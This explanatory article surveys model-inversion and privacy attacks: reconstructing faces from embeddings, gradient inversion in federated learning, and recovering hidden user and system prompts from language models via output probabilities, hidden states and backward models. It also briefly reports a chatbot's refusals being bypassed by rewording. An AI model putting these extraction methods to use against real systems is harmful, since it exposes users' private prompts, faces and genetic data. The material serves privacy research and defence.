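According to *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), earlier diffusion-based attacks needed days of computation for each target model and produced only low-resolution images. *DiffMI* uses a ready-made diffusion model. It also targets a more common kind of face recognition, used in many commercial systems. These systems convert each enrolled user's photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and compare it with the embedding of each new photograph, rather than choosing from a fixed list of names. The attacker has obtained a stored embedding and tries to reconstruct the face of the person it represents, who need not appear in the model's training data.

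First, the attack prepares a pool of noise patterns, which it can reuse for any victim. It discards patterns that fail a statistical test for similarity to random noise, and those from which the diffusion model does not generate a detectable face. Next, it selects the patterns whose faces have embeddings most similar to the stolen embedding. Finally, it makes small changes to these patterns, each within a set limit, to increase the similarity.

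Above a certain similarity score, continuing the search raised the target model's score only slightly and made other face-recognition models less likely to accept the picture as the same person. Wang and colleagues therefore stop when the score reaches the highest value that the target model gives to two real photographs of one person.

As with Plug & Play, the goal is a picture of the right person rather than a copy of the original photograph. An attack counts as successful if recognition models other than the target match the reconstruction to the victim, which is stronger evidence of a leaked identity than the target model's own score. The reconstruction is also compared with photographs other than the one that produced the stolen embedding. Between 84% and 93% of attacks succeeded against two systems designed to resist inversion.

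### Reconstructing training pictures from the weights alone

These attacks all rely on what a generator has learned from other people's photographs. *TLDR* (Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, AISTATS 2026) attempts to reconstruct training pictures without an auxiliary data set or a ready-made generator. The attacker has only the finished classifier and some basic assumptions about images. An earlier version, *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024), explains the design in detail.

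At first, the attacker trains a new generator only to produce pictures that differ from one another and that the classifier assigns to the requested class. The classifier labelled the resulting pictures confidently, but they looked unlike anything in its training data.

Suhail and Sethi then added penalties based on three ways a classifier tends to treat its training images differently from arbitrary ones. It is more confident about them, and its answer changes less when someone alters them slightly. They also produce a small gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, because training has already reduced the error on them. Two more penalties favour smooth images and valid pixel values.

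The 2024 experiments used small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and common objects. The researchers attacked classifiers trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 60,000 pictures of digits or clothing, and on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pictures of house numbers or objects. The reconstructions generally got worse as the training set grew. Some reconstructions of objects were imperfect but captured the general structure of their class.

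The 2026 version extends the method to several classifier architectures and compares the reconstructions with the training pictures using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. *Privacy Preserving Properties* (2025) used the same index on the same four kinds of picture and found that how much leaks depends on the classifier's architecture.

Unlike attack accuracy, SSIM measures how closely a reconstruction resembles a particular picture. But handwritten 1s look much alike, so a typical digit can score well against some training example without being a copy of it. A more convincing test would check whether the reconstructions resemble the training pictures more closely than they resemble new pictures of the same kind.

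### Recovering exact records from shared training

Exact recovery is easier when the attacker can observe training. In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without pooling their records. Each one uses its own data to calculate how the model's weights should change, and sends only this update to a central server. Gradient inversion reconstructs the records from the update.

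A small example shows why this reconstruction can be exact. Suppose a model computes w₁a + w₂b + c from a person's answers a = 2 and b = 3, and the error has a slope of 0.5 with respect to the output. The error's slopes with respect to w₁, w₂ and c are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing the first two by the third gives 2 and 3, the person's answers, without any prior. If the model update averages this record with another, (3, 1), that has the same error slope, the division gives (2.5, 2), which matches neither record.

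For deep networks, the attacker usually has to search. They invent a picture x and a label y, calculate the update these would produce, and adjust them to minimise

d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*))

where x* and y* are the real picture and label, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights, and d measures the difference between the two gradients. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended such attacks to updates based on many pictures at once, to leaks that build up over several rounds of training, and to language models.

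The attack is much less effective against modern image models. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested it under conditions that favour the attacker, with one picture per update and a known label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture. Two revealed traces of colour, and two produced little but noise. Three object detectors trained in the normal way also resisted the attack.

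Valadi and colleagues first improved the attack to make sure that its weakness was not the cause of these failures. Some networks keep running averages of their internal values, in which the latest data count for 10% and the previous average for 90%. The server has the averages from before and after an update, so it can calculate the exact latest value as 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old one. With these values, the attack produced better reconstructions than earlier methods on one version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. On another version, which differed only in the order of operations inside each block, the reconstructions still showed nothing recognisable.

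Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images this way is unlikely in modern systems if the server follows the agreed procedure. They did not test servers that tamper with the model, or attackers who have a generator trained on similar images. Their finding also does not cover text or tabular data.

Tabular data may be more exposed. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack on fully connected networks, which are common for this kind of data. The attack can certify a reconstructed record as correct without access to the original. *SPEAR++* (2025) makes another exact method more practical at larger scale, but notes that researchers poorly understand when gradient inversion is a realistic threat.

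This uncertainty has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights they exchanged might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues cite the case as an example of how unclear risks can stop useful work. However, the project used tabular data, so their results on images do not show that the regulator was too cautious.

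## How can a hidden prompt be recovered from a language model?

People type questions about their health and plans into language models, and companies often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. An attacker can try to recover this text from the model's outputs or, with enough access, from its internal values.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. A hidden state is the list that a layer produces at one position. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, a hidden state depends only on the token at its own position and all the tokens before it, so only the state at the last position reflects the whole prompt.

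The model continues the text by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### Compressing the probabilities

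An early attack, Logit2Text, tried to infer the prompt from the probabilities of all tokens at the first step of the answer, which is 100,277 numbers for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) noticed that most of these numbers are redundant, because the model computes them all from a hidden state with only about 4,600 entries. Their method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), keeps just enough probabilities to preserve the information in the hidden state.

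A small example shows why this loses no information. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the four tokens in the vocabulary get the scores h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 0. If the hidden state is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1, 3 and 0, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 23.7%, 8.7%, 64.4% and 3.2%. Softmax divides every token's value by the same total, so the total cancels when the attacker divides one token's probability by another's. The natural logarithms of 23.7/3.2 and 8.7/3.2 are about 2 and 1, the two entries of the hidden state. The third token's probability adds no information, because its score is always the sum of the first two.

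In general, for a vocabulary of V tokens,

log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its row in the matrix and h is the hidden state. If h has D entries, D such differences normally determine it. An outsider who doesn't know the rows obtains the entries of h mixed together in an unknown way. But the mixture is the same for every prompt, so a second network can learn to read it. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some rows are almost combinations of others.

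### Reading several steps of the answer

The compression makes it practical to use many steps of the answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 steps would require fewer probabilities than Logit2Text needs for one. PILS feeds the compressed list from each step to an inverter, a network that reads the lists in order, like the words of a sentence, and writes out a prompt. Nazir and colleagues ran the target model on about two million known instructions, recorded the lists, and trained the inverter to reproduce the instructions from them. This took about a week on four graphics cards.

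The table shows the share of prompts that each attack recovered exactly from Meta's open model Llama 2 Chat. The general instructions resemble the inverter's training data, while the other two sets of prompts come from other sources.

| Attack | General instructions | Code prompts | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 23% | 17% | 7% |
| PILS, 1 step | 24% | 3% | 2% |
| PILS, 16 steps | 41% | 23% | 7% |
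| PILS, trained on 16 steps and given 32 | 45% | 57% | 10% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps and given 64 | 51% | 60% | 13% |

Longer answers help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt as they write. In one example, the inverter could identify the word "afraid" in the prompt only after the model had written "fear". Base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into assistants, repeat the prompt so much that asking for it works better than PILS. The best of several such requests recovered 62% of code prompts from the base version of Llama 2, compared with 48% for PILS.

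PILS did worse against Llama 3 Instruct. Trained on 16 steps and tested on 32, it recovered 33% of general instructions, 22% of code prompts and 5% of chatbot requests. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes it harder to invert. However, they trained the Llama 3 inverter for only half as many rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

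System prompts were also much harder to recover. Even after extra training on 50 examples, the overlap between recovered and real tokens was 51% on one collection of system prompts and 44% on another. An inverter trained on one model transfers poorly to others. On Mistral 7B, the inverter trained on Llama 2 reached an overlap of 38%, while output2prompt, an older attack that uses only the text of the answers, reached 61%. An attacker using PILS therefore needs to train an inverter for each target model.

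### Different prompts, different hidden states

PILS relies on a trained network that often guesses wrong. An attacker who has the hidden states can do better, because these states almost certainly belong to only one prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth (strictly, real-analytic) components. The designer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and trains the model for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, any two different prompts s and s′ then satisfy

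r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where θ stands for the trained weights and r is the final hidden state at the last position.

The toy model that computes 2a + b gives the same score, 7, for (2,3) and (3,1) only because its first weight is exactly twice its second. On a graph with one axis for each weight, the weights with this ratio form a line, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing exactly on it. With a and b limited to whole numbers from 0 to 3, there are only finitely many such lines, so the probability of landing on any of them is still zero. With weights of 2.01 and 1, for example, all sixteen pairs (a,b) get different scores.

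The proof for transformers uses the same idea. For any two prompts, the distance between their hidden states is zero either for all possible weights or only for a set of weights with no volume, like the line in the graph. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. They then show that a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto a set with no volume.

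The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round, so two different states that are very close can become identical. For example, with weights of 2.01 and 1, the pairs (2,3) and (3,1) score 7.02 and 7.03, which both round to 7.0. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same hidden state, even at rounding precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number when he rounded them to 4 bits.

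### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. The attacker needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position of the prompt. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "ab". The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that "a" reproduces the leaked state. They then try "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" reproduces the second state.

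Recovering a ten-token prompt one token at a time, with a vocabulary of 32,000, takes at most 320,000 tests, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. SipIt uses gradients to try the likeliest tokens first. On a compressed version of Mistral 7B, it tested about 60 tokens per position on average and recovered every prompt. It also recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an older model from OpenAI, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt.

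SipIt does not work if only the last hidden state leaks, because the attacker cannot check the first token separately from the rest. The theorem implies that this state still identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not show how to find it efficiently.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that starts with an arbitrary list of numbers in place of the unknown token and adjusts the list by gradient descent until the model's hidden state matches the leaked one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them. On ten-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, it recovered 67% exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SipIt recovered 100% of a shared set of 100 prompts and was more than 40 times faster than the most accurate version of the variant.

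The variant failed most often on commas and on common words such as "the", "and" and "of", because their lists of numbers are similar to those of many other tokens. It rarely failed on names, technical terms or digits, so a recovery that misses a few words may still reveal a patient's name or a test result.

The attacker can also check a recovered prompt by running the model on its tokens. If the resulting states match the leaked ones, the prompt is correct. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. A reconstructed face, by contrast, can be wrong even if the target model gives it a high score.

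### Why a short answer does not identify its prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia and ended each one with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", yet no two passages gave the same final hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 6.2 apart, and the researchers count states as identical only if they are within about a millionth of each other. The passages can therefore be told apart by the model's internal values, but not by the text of the answer, which is all that chatbot users normally see.

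A short answer may not identify the prompt that produced it, because there are far more possible prompts than answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token answers but more than a billion two-token prompts, so an average of 32,000 of these prompts must share each answer. Longer answers can distinguish more prompts, but differently worded requests often lead to the same text.

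The information disappears when the program picks a token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the full list of next-token probabilities is also almost surely unique to each prompt. One step of PILS should therefore be enough in principle to identify the prompt, but it recovered only 24% of general instructions. An inverter can fail to find the prompt even when the outputs contain enough information to identify it.

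Results vary widely for attacks that use only a model's text output. In tests by Nazir and colleagues, output2prompt recovered 21% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it recovered only 4% of user prompts from the same model. The two teams used different prompts, and Ye and colleagues made the model's answers much more random. They also tested six existing attacks, including output2prompt, on system prompts, and none recovered a single prompt exactly.

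Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to write text backwards. For training data, they had the target model continue from each token in its vocabulary for up to 256 tokens, then reversed the results. After further training on 400 real prompts and responses, the backward model read a response from its end and continued into the prompt. It recovered 65% of 100 short test prompts from one response each when the target was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model. With responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, it recovered 17%.

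Suhail and colleagues also count the attack as successful if it finds a different prompt that produces a similar response. By that standard, the attack is a form of input synthesis, which testers also use to search for prompts that produce a chosen output. A prompt found by the attack may reveal the topic of a user's question, but it does not prove what the user wrote.

### Stored embeddings of text and DNA

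Search systems often store an embedding of each document, as face-recognition systems do for each face. The attack vec2text guesses the text, computes the embedding of the guess, compares it with the stored one and revises the guess. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47% of health-related instructions and 25% of general ones exactly, apart from differences in capitals and surrounding spaces. These figures are for one version of one attack, so a better attack might recover more.

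*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tested whether the same risk applies to genetic data. The researchers imagined a research institution that shares embeddings of DNA sequences instead of the sequences. Three public models, Evo 2, NTv2 and DNABERT-2, produced a hidden state for each token of a sequence, and the researchers averaged these into one embedding. Averaging removes the explicit order of the tokens, but each hidden state can still carry information about neighbouring tokens.

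The attacker trains a decoder on sequences from the public human reference genome, each paired with its embedding. Kreuer and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how many single-letter edits would turn it into the original. Fewer edits gave a higher score, up to 1 for an identical sequence. Random sequences scored between 0.34 and 0.44.

| Model | Short sequences | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|
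| Evo 2 | 1.00 (15 letters) | 0.67 |
| NTv2 | 0.98 (10 letters) | 0.68 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 (10 letters) | 0.51 |

Most short stretches of DNA are the same in most people, so a reconstruction from an embedding can closely match a person's DNA without identifying them. Kreuer and colleagues therefore tested whether reconstructions of 25-letter stretches could identify individuals in a group of 1,000. The attacker had all 1,000 genomes and knew where each stretch came from. When the stretches were chosen to include common genetic differences, 32 were enough to identify the right person 99% of the time from Evo 2 or NTv2 embeddings. Reconstructions from DNABERT-2 embeddings were poor, but 256 stretches were still enough because small clues add up.

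The attack was harder with randomly chosen stretches, needing 512 for Evo 2 and NTv2 and 4,096 for DNABERT-2. In a separate test, the attacker had to work out the positions by matching the reconstructions to the reference genome. The attacker then needed 64 informative stretches for Evo 2 and 128 for NTv2, and identified fewer than half the people from DNABERT-2 embeddings. This attacker already has the genomes, so the new harm would come from whatever the institution shares with the embeddings, such as a diagnosis.

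### What an interface must expose

Each method needs something different from the provider. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that every text-embedding attack it surveys requires either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

| Method | What the attacker gets from the hidden input | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| PILS | Probabilities of slightly more tokens than the hidden state has entries, at each step | Many queries with known prompts |
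| Backward model of Suhail and colleagues | The text of one response | Many text queries and a few hundred example prompts |
| SipIt | Hidden states at every position in one layer | Weights up to that layer |
| vec2text | The embedding | Queries to the embedding model |
| DNA attack of Kreuer and colleagues | The averaged embedding | The same public model, and knowledge of the layer and averaging method |

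PILS can work even if the interface reveals only the top token's probability, as long as users can also raise the score of a chosen token, a setting called logit bias. The attacker searches for the smallest increase that makes the chosen token the top one. Subtracting this increase from the logarithm of the top token's original probability gives the logarithm of the chosen token's probability. Nazir and colleagues note that removing the setting blocks their attack, and that some providers have already done so. Removing it does not stop attacks that need only text.

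Ordinary chat services do not return hidden states, but some other systems share them. Ye and colleagues describe systems that spread a model's layers over several computers owned by different people, with each computer sending its hidden states to the next. If the model is openly available, the recipient can download the weights and run SipIt to recover the prompt. Stored caches of hidden states carry the same risk. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 settings for adding noise as a defence and found none that kept the states both moderately private and moderately useful.

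Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should have the same legal protection as the text they encode. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Because that opinion concerned training data, it does not cover the hidden states from a user's prompt, from which SipIt can recover the exact words.

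## When is a reconstructed input an adversarial example?

An attacker who inverts a face-recognition model keeps the pictures that the model scores with the highest confidence. These may show the right person, but they may also show a stranger, or a meaningless pattern that scores just as well. In that case the attacker has made an adversarial example, perhaps without meaning to.

### Two searches for a high score

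Inversion and the usual adversarial attack both look for an input x that raises the model's confidence P(y | x) in a chosen class y. They differ in where they look:

Inversion: maximise log P(y | x) over all plausible x

Adversarial attack: maximise log P(y | x) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is a real input, ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance of x from it, and ε is a small limit. If each pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with the value 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. A photograph of a cat therefore still looks like a cat, even if the model now labels it as a dog. Inversion has no starting photograph, so only the prior constrains the result.

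The two searches also share a history. According to *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), researchers discovered adversarial examples while trying to turn a network's internal values back into images.

### Type I and Type II examples

In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) distinguished two ways a model can disagree with a careful human. Let f(x) be the model's label for an input x, and h(x) the human's label. Suppose both labels are correct for x, and let x′ be an altered version of x.

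Type II: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x)

Type I: f(x′) = f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Tang and colleagues illustrate them with a classifier that labels 98.64% of handwritten digits correctly. A Type II attack alters a 3 so slightly that people still read it as a 3, but the classifier labels it an 8. A Type I attack redraws the 3 as an 8, but the classifier still labels it a 3.

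The two types exploit different flaws in a classifier. Suppose people recognise a bird by its beak and wings, while a classifier has learned to use the beak and the colour of the background. Tinting the background too faintly for anyone to notice could change the classifier's answer, making the image a Type II example. Giving the bird another species' wings would change a person's answer but not the classifier's, making the image a Type I example. Tang and colleagues call the background an "unnecessary" feature and the wings a "missing" one.

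A classifier can be very accurate and still have missing features. Tang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 0.8 or radius 1. The network had only 90 hidden units, so at least ten directions had no effect on its output. It misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random test points, and Type II examples were hard to find. Yet an attacker could move a point along the unused directions from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output.

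Protection against one type may therefore do nothing against the other. A classifier that labels every picture as a 3 is immune to Type II attacks on 3s, but any picture of another digit is a Type I example for it. In experiments on digits and faces, most of Tang and colleagues' Type I examples passed detectors designed to catch Type II examples.

### Fooling images

Inversion without a strong prior readily produces Type I examples. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this with an evolutionary algorithm that needs only a model's confidence scores. The algorithm stores the best picture found so far for each class, randomly changes one of them, and replaces any stored picture if the new one scores higher for that class. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but within 200 generations the algorithm produced pictures that looked like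 static, which a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with a median confidence of 99.99%.

A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only 22%, although it reached at least 99% for the pictures in 45 classes. A second version of the algorithm produced regular patterns instead of independent pixels, and the classifier's median confidence in these reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Some of the patterns contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Gradient ascent, the method most inversion attacks use, also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

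Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's main explanation is that a classifier divides the space of all possible pictures among its classes, although real pictures occupy only a small part of that space. A picture can therefore be deep inside the region for "lion" but far from any photograph of a lion. The classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture, but not P(x), the probability that such a picture would occur.

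The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes inversion as approximating P(x | y), the probability of a picture x given the label y. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(y | x) · P(x), so inversion needs both the classifier's confidence in the label and the probability of the picture itself. Suppose the classifier gives a patch of static a confidence of 99.99% and a real photograph 95%. The static ranks higher on confidence alone, but if the photograph is a million times more probable as a picture, it ranks far higher on P(x | y).

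The researchers also retrained the classifiers with the fooling images as a separate class. The digit classifier was as easy to fool as before, even after 15 rounds. The photograph classifier's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%, but it had partly learned to detect the style of the pattern generator. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of generator into the fooling class.

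### Confidently classified counterfeits

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, trained a generator to make such pictures in quantity, so that no new search is necessary for each one. It minimises

α · L_KL + β · L_CE + γ · L_cos + δ · L_orth

The first two terms measure how far the classifier's output is from 100% for the requested class and 0% for every other. The last two penalise pictures that resemble one another, and the Greek letters weight the terms. The researchers tested the method on small pictures of digits, clothing, house numbers and common objects. In the examples they show, the classifiers were almost completely confident, although the pictures looked unlike the training data.

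The study did not include human labels for the counterfeits or tests on a second classifier, so it contributes a faster method more than new evidence about how common counterfeits are. Suhail and Sethi also sought full classifier confidence when they used a generator to reconstruct training data, so a classifier's confidence does not show whether a search has found a counterfeit or a training-like picture.

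Fort and Whitaker show how much the prior matters with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable embeddings. They searched for a picture whose embedding matched a description such as "a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise that matched well. They then built the picture as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at once while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise. This favours broad shapes over fine patterns, and the results looked like natural scenes. Both kinds of picture can fit the same embedding because CLIP compresses 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers.

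A realistic picture can still be wrong. If two faces are equally plausible, and the model assigns 95% confidence to the real person's face and 99% to a stranger's, the search will select the stranger's. The result is a Type I example that looks like an ordinary portrait.

### Failed reconstructions that a second classifier accepts

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second classifier used to compute attack accuracy often accepts the target model's Type I adversarial examples.

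They begin with the definitions. Let x be a real photograph of person y and x′ a reconstruction that the target model T labels as y, although a careful human would say that it shows someone else. Then

T(x′) = T(x) = y and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

This is the formula for a Type I example. The match is correct, but it follows from the definitions alone and concerns only the result, not how it was produced. Tang and colleagues' attacker alters a known x, whereas an inversion attacker has never seen x. An unaltered photograph of a lookalike whom the model mistakes for y also satisfies the formula. Satisfying it therefore does not establish whether the reconstructions contain the kind of pattern that adversarial attacks exploit.

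Ho and colleagues looked for such patterns by testing for transfer, which occurs when an input that fools one model also fools another. They collected reconstructions that did not show the intended person and gave them to a second classifier. For comparison, they assigned random names from the private data to the same number of ordinary portraits of strangers and counted how often the classifier predicted the assigned name. PLGMI, one of the attacks in the table, trains its generator with labels from the target model.

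| Attack and private photographs | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Strangers' portraits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The very large gap shows that a second classifier's approval is weak evidence of a likeness, but hidden adversarial patterns may not be the cause. The reconstructions came from a search for pictures that the target model accepts, while the portraits were given random names. A failed reconstruction might have the right beard, hair and jaw, which both classifiers might rely on, and still look like somebody else to a person. A stricter comparison would use portraits of strangers whom the target model already mistakes for the named person.

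### Results from 27 attack set-ups

Ho and colleagues then replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that accepts both images and text. They gave Gemini each reconstruction along with four real photographs of the intended person and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They expected Gemini to share fewer of the target model's weaknesses because it was trained on different data and for a different purpose.

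They tested five attacks in 23 set-ups with undefended models and four with defended ones. The table gives five examples. KEDMI, like PLGMI, uses the target model to help train its generator. The last two columns show how often the second classifier accepted the pictures that Gemini had rejected and the pictures that Gemini had accepted.

| Attack and private pictures | Generator trained on | Attack accuracy, second classifier | Attack accuracy, Gemini | Accepted among Gemini's rejections | Accepted among Gemini's acceptances |
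|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | Flickr portraits | 91% | 28% | 90% | 95% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Faces in art | 73% | 2% | 72% | 91% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | Other CelebA faces | 99% | 74% | 99% | 98% |
| KEDMI, CelebA | Flickr portraits | 42% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| Plug & Play, dog breeds | Other dog pictures | 82% | 75% | 61% | 89% |

Gemini would accept about 284 of 1,000 reconstructions in the first row and reject the other 716. The second classifier would accept 269 of those 284 and 645 of those 716, so most of its 914 apparent successes would be pictures that Gemini rejects.

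Across the 23 undefended set-ups, the second classifier accepted between 41% and 99% of the pictures that Gemini rejected. Attack accuracy measured with Gemini never exceeded 80%, even where accuracy measured with the second classifier was close to 100%. Ho and colleagues separately tested the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues, and its accuracy fell only from 81% to 73%.

In several rows, the second classifier accepted the inputs Gemini rejected about as often as those Gemini accepted, so its verdict barely predicts Gemini's. Ho and colleagues conclude that the second classifier is unreliable. But the two acceptance rates would also be similar if Gemini's own answers were partly arbitrary, so the conclusion depends on how reliable those answers are.

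The choice of judge also changes which defences seem to work. One defence trains only the later layers of the target model on private photographs. It cut attack accuracy from 85% to 34% as measured by the second classifier, but only from 29% to 25% as measured by Gemini. Another defence removes some of the network's shortcut connections. Attack accuracy was higher than under the first defence when measured by the second classifier (43%), but lower when measured by Gemini (19%). Ho and colleagues suggest that the first defence mostly prevents misleading pictures from transferring.

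### Is a multimodal model a sound judge?

On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching people and 4% of non-matching ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed wording about identity. It then did about as well as Gemini. For one set-up, changing the reference photographs hardly affected the attack accuracy measured with Gemini. Rephrasing the question had a larger effect, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around an average of 29%.

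Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. Ho and colleagues showed each of 300 reconstructions to four people and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed, leaving out 85 that were probably the hardest to judge. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people judged a match, but also 23% of those they did not. It was about five times as likely to accept a wrong reconstruction as a wrong photograph.

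These errors suggest that Gemini's judgements overstate the success of some attacks, but a single error rate cannot correct all its results. Gemini accepted only 2% of the reconstructions from the generator trained on art, so it cannot have accepted 23% of failures everywhere.

In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini wrongly accepted 15% of failed reconstructions and the second classifier 44%. This supports Ho and colleagues' main finding that the usual measure exaggerates success. However, when Gemini's judgements are the reference instead of people's, the second classifier's error rate is above 44% in 22 of the 23 undefended set-ups. It is therefore less certain how much the usual measure exaggerates success than that it does.

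Other tests of multimodal models on real faces also give reason for caution. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) found that open models lag behind specialised face-recognition systems on tasks that demand high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates, which are measured at the setting where a system's false-accept and false-reject rates match. Four general-purpose models had equal error rates between 16% and 34% on one collection of faces. On a second collection, with fewer pictures per person, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a rate of about 35%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for open models, most of them small, and do not measure Gemini's accuracy.

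A later study from Ho's group, *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025), allows a direct comparison of all three kinds of judge. The researchers inverted models that take a picture as input and answer in words. They first trained each model to answer "Who is the person in the image?" with a name, then adjusted a generated face until the model gave the chosen name. The attack gives more weight to the parts of the name for which the model relies most on the picture.

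| Target model and private pictures | Second classifier | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, FaceScrub | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5, FaceScrub | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| MiniGPT-v2, FaceScrub | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FaceScrub | 13% | 32% | 54% |
| LLaVA, CelebA | 45% | 67% | 61% |
| LLaVA, dog breeds | 56% | 78% | 55% |

Here the second classifier usually underestimated the attack. The target models were built differently from the classifier, so misleading patterns may have transferred less, but the classifier must also have rejected many pictures that people accepted. Gemini's rate was close to the human rate for three of the face models, 22 points below it for Qwen2.5-VL and 23 points above it for dogs. The human rates, all between 53% and 61%, are also hard to interpret, because their meaning depends on how often the same people would accept a picture of a stranger.

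The study also confirms that the target model's output is a poor test of reconstructions made from that model. In the study's better attacks, the target model assigned the right name to more than 95% of the reconstructions, while people accepted little more than half.

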